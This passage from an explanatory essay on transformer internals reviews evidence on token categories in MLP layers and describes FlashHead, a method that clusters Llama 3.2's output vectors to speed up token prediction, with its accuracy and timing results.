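Token categories also poorly predict which tokens need an MLP's non-linear step. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) trained a gate to predict this need in GPT-2 medium. The gate's score is the probability that it ranks a token that needs the step above one that doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. In the last layer, the gate scored 0.567 using only the token's embedding, 0.605 using only the contextual part of the vector, and 0.609 using both. Content words needed the step more than punctuation did in every layer, but the differences within each category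 were much larger than those between categories. Even the best score is low, so context doesn't predict the need well either.

### Choosing a cluster, then a token

The output layer is the part least able to work by category, because it must pick out a single token. It computes the dot product of the final vector with every token's output vector. Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the output matrix contains roughly a fifth of the parameters in the version with about 1.2 billion.

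Tranheden, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *FlashHead*, reduced this work by clustering the output vectors. They used a version of k-means that compares directions and gives every cluster the same number of tokens, which produced 8,016 clusters of 16. To predict a token, FlashHead then works in two stages:

1. It scores the centre of each cluster and keeps the 512 clusters with the highest scores.
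2. It computes the ordinary logits of the 8,192 tokens in those clusters and chooses the highest.

FlashHead computes 16,208 dot products instead of 128,256. When the model samples a token instead of taking the most probable one, FlashHead also samples the clusters.

FlashHead chose the same token as the full output layer in about 100 percent of cases on two collections of English prompts, and in 97 percent on a multilingual collection. The model's scores on seven benchmarks stayed within 0.01 of the originals. Some other models lost more. Gemma-3-1B, for instance, fell from 0.55 to 0.49 on a test of following instructions.

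The output layer's running time on a laptop graphics chip fell from 1.94 to 0.40 milliseconds per token. With weights stored in 4 bits, the whole model's time fell from 3.60 to 2.06 milliseconds, making it 1.75 times as fast. The speedup was only 1.13 times in a model with eight billion parameters, where the output layer is a smaller part of the computation. Tranheden and colleagues work at Embedl, which developed the method.

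FlashHead's first stage only narrows the choice of token, by a factor of about 16, much as clusters of keys narrow the search when they are used to speed up attention. One cluster contains "check", "checks", "checking" and several spellings of "Check", so its centre can't determine which form fits "She always … the tyres". Unlike a class-based n-gram model, FlashHead uses the full context again to choose within the clusters.

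With only 128 clusters (2,048 tokens), the search still found the full layer's choice in 98 and 99 percent of cases on the English prompts and 93 percent on the multilingual ones. Tranheden and colleagues didn't test fewer than 128 clusters, so their results don't show how often the single best cluster contains the right token.

Most of the example clusters are also narrower than categories such as "noun" or "animal". Several consist largely of variants of one word, and another collects software-testing tools such as JUnit and NUnit. Others look less coherent, such as one containing "district", "disturb" and "distress", and one containing "amnesty", "exponential" and "ambush". Requiring clusters of equal size may force some tokens into clusters that fit them poorly, but it didn't reduce accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks, where equal clusters scored 0.381 and unequal ones 0.371. Rebuilding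 the clusters five times from scratch also barely changed the results, so FlashHead's accuracy doesn't identify one correct grouping of the vocabulary.

| Part | Kind of category | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Overlapping groups of tokens that occur in similar contexts | Strong that text statistics produce the similarities, weak that tokens form separate groups |
| MLP keys | Single tokens, types of symbol, names or topics; most have no clear pattern | Weak, since one annotator judged 50 neurons from one layer |
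| MLP values | Groups of related output words | Weak for token categories, since the evidence is mainly examples |
| Output layer | Small clusters, often variants of one word | Strong that clusters can narrow the search, but the final choice still needs a score for each token |
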